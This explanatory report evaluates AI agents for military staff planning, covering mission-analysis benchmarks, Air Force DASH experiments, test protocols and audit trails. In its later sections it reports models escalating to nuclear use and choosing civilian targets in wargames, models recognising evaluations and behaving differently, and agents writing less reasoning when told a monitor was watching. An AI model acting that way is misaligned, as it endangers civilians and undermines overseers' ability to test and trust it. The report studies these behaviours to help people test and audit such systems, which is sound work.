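Across the sixteen main models, the briefs met 58 percent of the requirements that one document answered outright, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that needed inference. Every model followed this pattern. The results also varied by part of the brief:

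| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must and must not do | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Risk | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander will need | 31% |

The models were better at describing a situation than at anticipating the decisions it would require. The last row covers questions whose answers could change the commander's decision. One Claude Opus 5 brief on Gulf Guardian included the question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available but did not connect it to the decision that depended on it. At the port, "Can the bridge carry a loaded bus?" belongs in this row, and the brief should state that the commander needs the answer before the convoy leaves.

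About 60 percent of the unmet requirements were omitted entirely, another 8 percent were incomplete, and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported. The researchers sorted the failures by keywords in the judge's explanations, which left 28 percent unclassified.

These figures show that omissions are common, but they are a poor guide to how often briefs state something false. Each requirement specifies something the brief should contain, so a brief usually fails one by leaving something out. The judge also never saw the packet, so it could catch an invented fact only if a rubric item happened to cover it. The judge found about four of the rubric's listed mistakes per brief. In the part on known facts, briefs made 44 percent of the listed mistakes, compared with 27 percent across all parts. Even if the judge overcounted, this is worrying for the port, where treating an undated picture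 as proof is a mistake of this kind.

The word limit explains part of the problem. Without it, eighteen of the twenty models scored higher, and the average score across all twenty rose by about 0.1. Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first, because the limit had cut off 27 of its 30 briefs. GPT-6 Astra, which had stayed within the limit, gained 0.08 by writing three times as much, about 7,000 words. A headquarters can therefore get some of the missing material by accepting longer briefs, but its officers then have to read them. Giving the models more time to reason did not help consistently. It changed the scores of the five models tested by at most 0.08, and some got slightly worse.

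### Why a gap is harder to see than a mistake

An officer can check a statement by opening the document it cites, but to notice an omission, the officer has to know what the brief should have contained. For the longest packet, that takes close to three hours of reading before the analysis starts, and an officer who had done that reading would have little need for the agents' brief.

One document in Gulf Guardian lists seven partner governments and what each offers, including two that would take in people leaving Cuba. Claude Opus 5 cited this passage three times in a brief but wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer checking the citations would have found no errors, and nobody would have noticed the omission until someone had to telephone the embassies. At the port, a brief could cite the road report correctly in every paragraph without mentioning that nobody knows the age of the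 picture it is based on. A vote among the agents would not catch such omissions, because they cannot vote on a point that none of them raised.

Writing a list of questions before reading the brief could help if the questions are as specific as those on a good approval form. Every model in MA-Bench was prompted to list the information the commander would need and the decision each item supported, but the models still met less than a third of those requirements.

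Another of Claude Opus 5's three briefs on the same crisis did name all seven governments. This suggests a simple remedy, which the researchers did not test. The model could write several briefs separately, and their lists of facts, risks and open questions could then be merged. Merging would keep a warning that appears in only one draft, which a majority vote would drop. The merged list would also include every draft's mistakes, so somebody would have to check the additions. This is still safer than leaving entries out, because an officer can check a doubtful entry against its source but can't check one that is missing.

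### What 62 percent means

The 62 percent score is hard to judge because nobody knows how a human staff would score. The planners graded briefs written by models and wrote none themselves. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write one, so they used the experts' time for the rubric instead. Human staffs also leave things out, as the Army War College students did with Taiwan. The results can therefore show where models are weak, but not whether a headquarters would be better off without them.

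The researchers also did not test whether a higher score leads to a better plan. That link needs separate evidence, because one plan in the IFPV study read well but performed badly in the simulator.

All the results come from single models working in one pass. A team of agents might find more, for example by having one agent look only for missing items, or it might lose facts when one agent passes work to another. A headquarters could find out by grading a team's brief with the same rubric. The test also covers only one step of planning, under American joint doctrine.

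A planning system can also fail to finish a brief. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, including all five on one crisis. The researchers graded these fragments as they stood, which lowered the model's score from 0.51 to 0.43. A staff should check before an emergency whether its model can complete briefs on the relevant subjects.

Three of the paper's four authors work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company's sales page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, describes commercial language models as lacking military data and doctrine, and offers agents trained on both. A test in which unaided commercial models miss much of the analysis supports that pitch. However, the company has released the packets, rubrics, briefs and verdicts, so a sceptical planner can regrade the briefs.

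### Fourteen students against two

MA-Bench has no human briefs for comparison. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a trial that did include a human comparison, but measured quality much less carefully. It took place at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis by the usual method, with minimal help from AI. Two others did the same task with agents they had built on Palantir's Vantage platform.

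The pair used four agents. The lead agent read the whole scenario and drafted the tasks, assumptions and estimates. An intelligence agent worked only from the main order, the intelligence annex and doctrine. A third agent combined their output into a timeline and a mission statement. A fourth turned everything into slides without access to the original documents, so it could not restore anything the others had dropped. The agents ran on models roughly equivalent to GPT-4.1, which are much older than most of those in MA-Bench. Current models would probably do better.

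The fourteen students took about five hours and the pair two. That is about 70 person-hours against 4, a much bigger difference than the three hours that Weist and Kepley emphasise. But the students were there to learn, and anyone trying to save labour would assign fewer than fourteen people to the job.

The listed times of four and a half hours for analysis, half an hour for slides and half an hour for rehearsal add up to five and a half hours, not five. The total may leave out the rehearsal. The pair spent one of their two hours setting up the agents and the other generating the products. Those two hours include no separate time for rehearsing the brief or checking it against the scenario, both of which a real staff would have to do.

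Weist and Kepley rated the agents' brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depend mainly on graphics. The intelligence section reached only 30 percent because the agent could describe a map overlay but not draw it. But they judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

"Equivalence" is a poor measure of quality. The scale defines 100 percent as an exact match with the human product, so a clearer mission statement could lower the score, and the agents would lose no points for omitting something the students had also missed. The article does not explain who graded the briefs, how they arrived at the percentages, or whether they knew which team had written each brief. There was also only one run, and with a different scenario or pair of students, 60 percent could easily have been 40 or 80.

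The most useful finding may be that the agents' brief had no risk assessment, an omission Weist and Kepley attribute to a gap in the instructions. Better instructions would presumably have produced a risk section, but perhaps not a complete one. The MA-Bench prompt explicitly included risks, and the models met 46 percent of the risk requirements.

The trial makes it plausible that two trained officers with agents can produce a text draft in an afternoon. The college could test whether such a draft is good enough by repeating the exercise with several teams and having instructors grade unlabelled briefs against a rubric written beforehand.

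### Where the 36 percent comes from

The 36 percent time saving that Scale AI advertises may come from a better test, but the public can't examine that test. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a Breaking Defense item that credits the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which the summary does not name. Planning teams reportedly finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The same item promotes an eBook from Scale AI.

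On the eBook's download page, Scale AI promises real-world results from Thunderforge, the Pentagon's project for planning agents, and presents the 36 percent figure as a cut in "strategic and operational planning time." That is a much bigger claim than a 36 percent cut in mission analysis time. If mission analysis takes a third of total planning time, such a cut shortens planning by only 12 percent. The company's sales page goes back to applying the figure to mission analysis but gives no source.

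No report of the original test appears to be public. The figure appears in the vendor's material and in a summary of a promotional item, neither of which gives the number of teams, the planning task or the grading method. It is also unclear whether the test used the Thunderforge software.

Still, the design in the summary is right for a headquarters because it compares planners who have agents with planners who don't, and checks the quality of the work as well as the time. The gain is also more believable because it is smaller than in the college trial, where the time fell by 60 percent. People who read and correct a draft can't work at the speed of the software.

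### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than any other service, from a test series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams take about two weeks to build AI tools for a small part of battle management, and military crews then work on simulated problems with and without the tools. Most of the problems involve combat, and they are narrower than a mission analysis. The figures below come from the Air Force and from interviews with its officers in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

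| Experiment | People alone | With AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | No time given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Disputed |
| DASH-3, 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's estimate | No figure |

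Accounts of DASH-2 differ in tone. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the tools' accuracy as on par with people's. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts may be true, since DASH-3 showed that people in a hurry also produce bad options.

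The mistakes in DASH-2 were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a tool that proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks complete, and only someone who knows both the sensor and the forecast will see the problem. This kind of mistake resembles the omissions in MA-Bench.

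DASH-3 also tested weather only in part. The U.S. Air Force reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The tools may therefore have had few chances to repeat the earlier mistake in the experiment that produced the 97 percent figure. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' results alongside that figure.

The figure for human crews in DASH-3 has problems beyond the deliberate stress and the tidied data that favoured the best tool. According to Breaking Defense, the crews had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to learn, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the programme's framework for producing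 a plan that a force can carry out.

Speed figures like those from DASH-2 don't include the time needed to check the options. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each one. People who take 16 minutes to draft three options then need 22 minutes for drafting and checking, while the tool's ten options take just over 20. The time saved falls from almost 16 minutes to less than two, although the commander gets ten options instead of three. Checking only three of the tool's options would cut the total to about six minutes, but a person or a tool would have to pick those three.

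Checking AI tools' output gets harder as the number of options grows. The Department of War reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes each, checking the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem would take ten hours. In one case, only 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 percent. Even with that change, a commander could not tell which options were invalid.

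MASH, the follow-on experiment in May 2026, came closer to an agentic staff because it chained three kinds of tool. The first identified what the crew could act on, the second matched resources to the task, and the third built complete courses of action. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an Air Force account by Henley, describes crews testing the tools' logic and developers fixing problems on the spot, but gives no error rate. Error rates are especially important in a chain. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated and uncorrected, the chain is right only about 73 percent of the time.

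A captain estimated that the crew, using the tool, completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. The crew had also had a week of practice, so the tool may not account for all of the speedup. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

The latest DASH experiment made a better comparison because software measured crews' runs both with and without the companies' tools. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that crews and developers saw the measurements immediately, but includes none of them. The Army took COA-GPT, its tool for drafting courses of action, to a large exercise in July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory said the aim was to cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but did not publish how the tool performed.

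Ohlund wants future DASH experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more like the choice at the port, where all three options are viable and each has a different drawback. Counting viable options would then be a poor measure of performance, and the Air Force would need graders who can judge whether a crew noticed what mattered.

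## How can a whole staff protocol be tested before it is used?

Most of the results so far describe a single model or tool, but a headquarters would use a whole protocol, including handovers, a voting rule, deadlines and officers. The protocol can fail even if the model works well, for example when a handover at the port leaves out the doubt about the bridge. A good protocol can also make up for a weak model. For example, a fixed rule on bridge loads would help when an agent fails to check them.

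*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing each system as its users have configured it, because prompts, documents and tools can change how a model behaves. A headquarters could start with MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed it to grade a brief regardless of how a system produced it. But a brief is only one product of a protocol, so a full test has to continue until the commander decides.

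### A controlled comparison

If the headquarters wants to know whether its agents should exchange evidence before they vote, it needs two versions of the protocol that differ only in that exchange. If the new version also gets a newer model, nobody can tell which change improved the plans. The headquarters also needs to know whether a team of agents is worth having, which requires two more versions.

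| Version | How it works | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only | Five agents rank the options separately, then vote | The starting point |
| Exchange, then vote | The same agents exchange evidence once before voting | Whether the exchange helps |
| Single agent | One agent reads everything and may use as much computing as the team | Whether the team is worth its cost |
| Human staff | Officers plan in the usual way, without agents | Whether agents improve on current practice |

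The comparison could then run as follows:

1. The test team writes down the versions, the measures and the smallest difference that would change the headquarters' choice. It does this before the first run, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards.
2. Planners write scenarios that neither the models nor the officers have seen. Each packet contains only what a staff would have at that moment. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept back documents that a staff writes after mission analysis, such as the commander's final list of information requirements, because they would give away answers. Their packets are now public, so future models may learn from them.
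3. The same model runs every agent version on every scenario several times.
4. Officers review the results at the decision gates under the same time limits, and each officer sees a scenario only once. Someone who has already found the bad picture of the bridge can't judge a second plan with fresh eyes.
5. Graders score the finished plans in a common format, without vote counts or agent names that would show which version produced them.
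6. The test team averages the repeated runs within each scenario and compares the versions scenario by scenario.

The human staff is the most expensive part of the test, which is why MA-Bench has none. A headquarters could limit the human comparison to some of the scenarios. It could also give agents to half of its teams for one scenario and to the other half for the next, so that a few talented officers don't decide the result.

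Five separate measures cover most of what a commander would want to know. A single score would hide too much, such as whether a quick plan was dangerous or a good plan left no usable record.

| Measure | How to count it | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Graders apply a list of requirements written beforehand | Does the plan provide ambulances for the sick? |
| Time | From the order's arrival to the commander's decision, including checks | How long until the drivers can have their timings? |
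| Dangerous recommendations | Graders count cases from an agreed list, before and after the gates | Loaded buses cross a bridge that nobody has checked |
| Errors caught at gates | Share of planted errors that officers stop, and share of sound items they reject | Does the chief planner query the undated picture? |
| Completeness of the record | A reviewer who did not see the run answers factual questions from the record alone | Which picture did the road report use, and who accepted it? |

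It makes sense to set a limit on the rate of dangerous recommendations first and compare only the versions that stay below it. This takes many runs, because serious mistakes may be rare. If 40 independent runs produce no dangerous recommendation, the true rate could still be about 7 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 runs without one. The software can complete that many without officers, but those runs don't test the gates. And 300 runs of the port scenario would not show how well the protocol works in a flood.

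### How many scenarios it takes

With ten scenarios, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues could measure a model's score to within about 0.08 either way. A change in the protocol may well have a smaller effect than that. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many:

10 × (0.08 / 0.04)² = 40

Forty scenarios is a sensible number to plan for, but comparing two protocols may take fewer because both are tested on the same crises. A hard crisis will usually lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared effect. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, about 16 scenarios will measure the difference to within 0.04. If the scores are unrelated, it takes about 80. A trial with ten scenarios would give the headquarters a rough idea of whether the number it needs is closer to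 16 or 80.

Running the same ten scenarios more times reduces the effect of luck within each one, but it can't show whether those ten scenarios are typical.

### Breaking things on purpose

Ordinary scenarios may never trigger the failures that matter most. The test team therefore has to introduce faults and watch what the protocol does.

| Fault | What the test team changes | What a sound protocol does |
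|---|---|---|
| Stale source | Replaces a current report with an old one | Shows the date and marks everything that depends on the report as unconfirmed |
| Missing agent | Stops one agent before it answers | Tells the officers which view is missing |
| Lost link | Cuts the connection to a database or between two agents | Stops treating the last data received as current |
| Conflicting order | Adds a message that contradicts the original order | Stops and asks a named human which order applies |

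A missing agent can be hard to notice. If the legal agent stops working and the software counts silence as "no objection", a plan that has had no legal review will look lawful. A lost link can also be hard to notice, since an agent that no longer receives road reports may keep describing the roads as they were yesterday.

For the port, the test team could prepare two packets that are identical except for the date on file 4471, the picture of the bridge. In one packet the picture is from this morning, and in the other it is fourteen months old. The team runs each protocol 20 times on each packet and counts how often the commander receives a warning about the bridge. Invented results might look like this:

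| | Warnings with the old picture | Warnings with the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Exchange, then vote | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A test with only the old picture would favour the first protocol. But that protocol warns almost as often when the picture is fine, so officers would soon learn to ignore it. The second protocol misses more old pictures, but its warnings are better evidence that the picture is old. Six misses in 20 are probably too many for a bridge. A fixed rule that flags any old picture would be easy to add.

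The test team should also find out where the warning disappears. If the intelligence agent mentions the date in 19 of 20 runs but the timetable includes it in only three, the handover needs fixing, and a better model may not help. If the warning reaches the screen every time and the officer still approves the plan, the problem is at the approval gate. The team must then repeat the exercise with other stale sources, such as last week's fuel count.

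### Models in simulated crises

Fault tests can only cover failures that somebody has thought of. Simulated crises can reveal other tendencies in the models, and several recent studies have used such simulations to examine decisions about the use of force.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, so the percentages below come from only 14 appearances per model.

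| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs careful reading because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen very severe actions itself, but only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

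GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the difference. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of all choices.

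Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games, which allowed many more repetitions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control, starting a nuclear programme and stopping another state's programme. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, then asked eight models each resulting question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

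In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. Recommendations for actual use stayed below 2 percent for every model. The share depended more on which country the models advised than on the wording, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share significantly for three models, by up to 8 percentage points. The researchers don't call the country differences bias, because some states do have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use.

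The models were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, they included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked at civilian harm in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old. All three chose civilian targets in breach of the law of armed conflict, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. The study's average value for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

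Most of these numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with people, though the people were groups of students on American university courses instead of officers. The models and students faced the same four crises and chose from the same lists of actions. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but so did the students. Some of the escalation in such studies may therefore come from the way the scenarios unfold.

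In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, the figure fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what random choices among the three to six available actions would produce. Part of the fall may have occurred because one of the four scenarios, a wildfire, had only one round. It was the closest to the port and produced the highest agreement, so it raised only the first-round figure.

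### From playing a president to advising a staff

Payne's percentages don't predict how often a staff agent at the port would recommend something reckless. Payne's models played leaders of nuclear powers, with a rival to beat, a reputation to protect and assigned personalities, such as a leader with a taste for risk. A staff agent would work under orders from above, with a legal officer nearby and a commander who can reject its advice. Jensen and colleagues came closer to staff work by asking models to recommend a course of action, but each model answered alone and had to choose from a fixed list.

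The patterns are more useful than the percentages because a headquarters can look for each pattern in its own protocol. To test for the deadline effect, the team can run the port scenario twice with identical facts, once with twelve hours before the order is due and once with two. The shorter deadline may justify a different route if fighting is approaching, but it would not by itself justify dropping the check on the bridge, so the graders have to decide beforehand which changes would be reasonable.

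Given the absence of concessions, the tests should also include scenarios where the best answer is to wait, ask for help or tell higher headquarters that a task is impossible. A staff sometimes has to recommend one of these, and without such scenarios, a protocol that always proposes action will get a good score.

Repeated runs are necessary for the same reason. If a protocol recommends something dangerous in one run out of five, a single test will miss it 80 percent of the time, and five runs will still miss it 33 percent of the time. Voting may reduce this instability, but it can also hide it, because a commander who receives one confident recommendation can't see that another run would have produced a different one.

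Drinkall's rising casualty values are a reason to test a whole day of planning instead of one decision. An agent that is careful with the sick at 06:00 may accept more risk to them at 18:00, after a dozen changes to the plan.

### Wording and missing answers

A result can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answer options on every run and found that position usually had little effect, but on arms control, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of two options 65 percent of the time, regardless of which option it was. A test team should therefore shuffle the order of routes A, B and C, and have several officers write the same request in their own words. If the recommendation changes with the author, the same weakness will appear in service.

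Fixed lists of answers can also distort test results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original options did not allow. At the port, a model that must choose A, B or C can't propose sending a motorcyclist to look at the bridge before anyone decides.

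The lack of correct answers is harder to fix. Nobody can rerun a war to see whether another plan would have worked, and a good decision can still turn out badly. A poor decision can also succeed by luck, as an evacuation over an unchecked bridge might if the bridge happened to hold. A test can avoid part of this problem by grading facts and procedure, where correct answers exist. For example, a test team that puts an old picture in the packet can check whether the protocol detects that it is out of date. On questions of value, such as whether to wait for the aircraft, the headquarters can compare the plans with those of experienced officers and ask several graders for their reasons. Agreement with officers is still weak evidence of quality, since the officers may share the agents' blind spots.

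### Models that suspect a test

All these tests depend on agents behaving the same way in a test as in service. That has become a less safe assumption in 2026, because models now often recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and that the company finds their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result.

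The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

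A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic's audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

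AI models can behave worse in a test than in real use, according to a November 2026 OpenAI study reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although people usually worry that models will behave better when they suspect a test. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

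The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, so the exact gap is uncertain. At the port, an agent that suspects a trap may look for the old picture and find it, while one that thinks the test is about speed may not look. In either case, the score partly measures how well the agent guessed the purpose of the exercise.

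More realistic tests help because models are less likely to recognise them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setting that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use. The setting may not work on later models, because OpenAI has found that newer models recognise tests that seemed realistic to older ones. Models can recognise even scenarios built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent data. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic is also working on realism but acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than it can detect.

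In a headquarters test, planted faults should therefore look like ordinary neglect. An old picture with a plausible file name is better than one in an otherwise perfect packet. The test team should separately report the results of every run in which an agent mentions a test, though some agents may suspect one without writing it down. Monitoring should also be the same as in service. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which would affect the measure of the record's completeness.

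The most realistic test is a *shadow run*, in which the agents work on the live data of a real operation but can't send orders or reserve anything. The human staff plans as usual and sees the agents' recommendation only after the commander has decided. The test team can then compare the recommendation with the human plan, which takes little extra work. But the team can't safely plant an old picture in live data that the human staff also uses, and on most days the picture of the bridge will be recent. A headquarters could therefore complete dozens of shadow runs without learning how its protocol handles an old picture.

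## What should the audit trail record, and how is it protected from alteration?

A headquarters can test its protocol for months and still make a bad decision. Suppose the agents at the port voted by distributing points, the commander approved route B at 07:10, and two hours later the convoy of buses stopped short of a bridge it could not cross. An investigator would have only what the software and the officers saved that morning, and could not recover a search result or a screen that the software did not keep. The headquarters therefore has to decide in advance what its audit trail will record.

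### What a reviewer needs to know

| What to record | The reviewer's question | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which software produced this answer? | The intelligence and operations agents ran on the same model |
| Instructions | What task and limits did the agent have? | The standing prompt, plus "find the fastest safe route" |
| Sources as they stood | What evidence did the agent receive? | A copy of file 4471, with the date of the photograph or "unknown" |
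| Tool calls | What did the agent look up or change? | A map search at 06:12 returned one picture |
| Messages between agents | What did one agent pass to another? | "Bridge open", without the date |
| Each agent's answer and dissent | Who disagreed, and did anyone switch? | Five rankings before the exchange of evidence and five after it |
| Aggregation rule | How did the answers become one recommendation? | Cumulative voting: B 50 points, C 40, A 35 |
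| What the human saw, and for how long | What could the commander have known? | An image of the screen, open for 94 seconds |
| Approval, change or rejection | What did the human decide? | The commander approved route B unchanged |
| Authority | What gave this person the right to decide? | The order from higher headquarters and the risk it accepts |
| Outcome | What happened next? | The convoy stopped short of the bridge |

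Some of these are easy to record in a form that later proves useless. The software has to save a copy of the picture, not just a link to file 4471, because someone may replace or delete the file the next day. It also has to record the date of the photograph separately from the date of the file, since a picture that entered the database yesterday can show the bridge as it was fourteen months ago. The record should include searches that found nothing too, because reviewers will judge a staff that looked for a newer picture and found none very differently from one that never looked.

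Missing answers need separate entries, such as "legal agent: no answer by 06:40". Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the agent didn't answer or the entry was lost. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) also ask that changes to an agent's memory be documented. If an agent relies on "bridge open", stored in its memory during yesterday's session, today's tool calls won't show the source.

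Recording approvals is harder than it seems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm requires a person to approve each external email that has an attachment. The approval must go through a separate authorisation server and name the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the server holds no matching permission. The click shows that someone using that account pressed a button, but not that anyone with authority agreed to send that file to that address.

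The same distinction applies at the port. The commander's approval should name the route, the departure time and the version of the plan. Otherwise, a plan that changes at 07:30 can go out under an approval the commander gave at 07:10 for the earlier version.

### What the existing proposals cover

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action an agent takes:

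- the action that the model proposed;
- the rules that the software checked, and the result;
- any human approval, including the prompt on the approver's screen;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the sources that the agent used;
- the versions of the software;
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one.

These fields describe a single agent's action well, and the practice of recording what the model proposed separately from what ran is worth copying. But none of them holds a vote, a dissenting view or an aggregation rule, so a staff that combines several agents' answers has to add fields for these.

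The proposals differ on whether to keep the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes logging an agent's goals, plans and confidence, along with every human decision to approve, modify or deny an action. At a minimum, a staff should keep every explanation that reached an officer or another agent, whether or not it gives the true cause of the answer.

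An international consensus on AI safety that grew out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore also favours recording an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. One of its ten principles for managing agents is auditability, meaning that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it works and afterwards. Most usefully for a headquarters, the consensus has the developer build the logging, the organisation that uses the agents adapt and protect it, and whoever runs the orchestrator keep the trail coherent across agents. A headquarters that buys its five agents from three companies would therefore have to settle a common format in the contracts, because no single vendor can supply one later.

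*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that starts earlier, with the history of the model itself. In one example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. The bank must then find out which version was live, which prompt template it used and who approved its release, but the answers are scattered across configuration files and emails. The proposed trail records approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control) in the same log as the technical events, each with an owner, a reason and any conditions.

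At the port, an entry of this kind might show that a board had cleared the intelligence agent to summarise road reports but not to judge bridges. Part of the inquiry would then shift from the commander's choice to whoever gave the agent the task. Ojewale and colleagues' design also lets an organisation make some entries compulsory, such as an approval before a deployment. The port's software could likewise refuse to send drivers an order that has no matching approval. The researchers built a small software library to show that their design is practical, but did not test whether it helps an investigator.

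### The port decision as a graph

A log in time order leaves the investigator to find the connections between entries. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, stores the connections themselves. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain its three basic classes:

- An *entity* is a thing, such as a picture, a report or a plan.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as writing the report.
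- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. In this sense the commander is an agent too.

Named links join them. The activity "assess the bridge" *used* file 4471, and the road report *was generated by* that activity. The activity *was associated with* the intelligence agent, which *acted on behalf of* the intelligence officer. The arrows point from later things to earlier ones, so a reviewer starts with the result and follows them into the past. With the activities left out, the port decision looks like this:

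- order for route B → recommendation → count of points → five rankings
- intelligence agent's ranking (B first) → road report → file 4471
- operations agent's ranking (B first) → convoy timetable → file 4471
- logistics agent's ranking (C first) → patient list and bus count
- legal agent's ranking (C first) → patient list and orders from higher headquarters
- challenger's ranking (A first) → drivers' reports on the coast road

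Both votes for B are based on the same image. Software can follow these arrows in a moment and display "two votes, one source" on the commander's screen before the approval.

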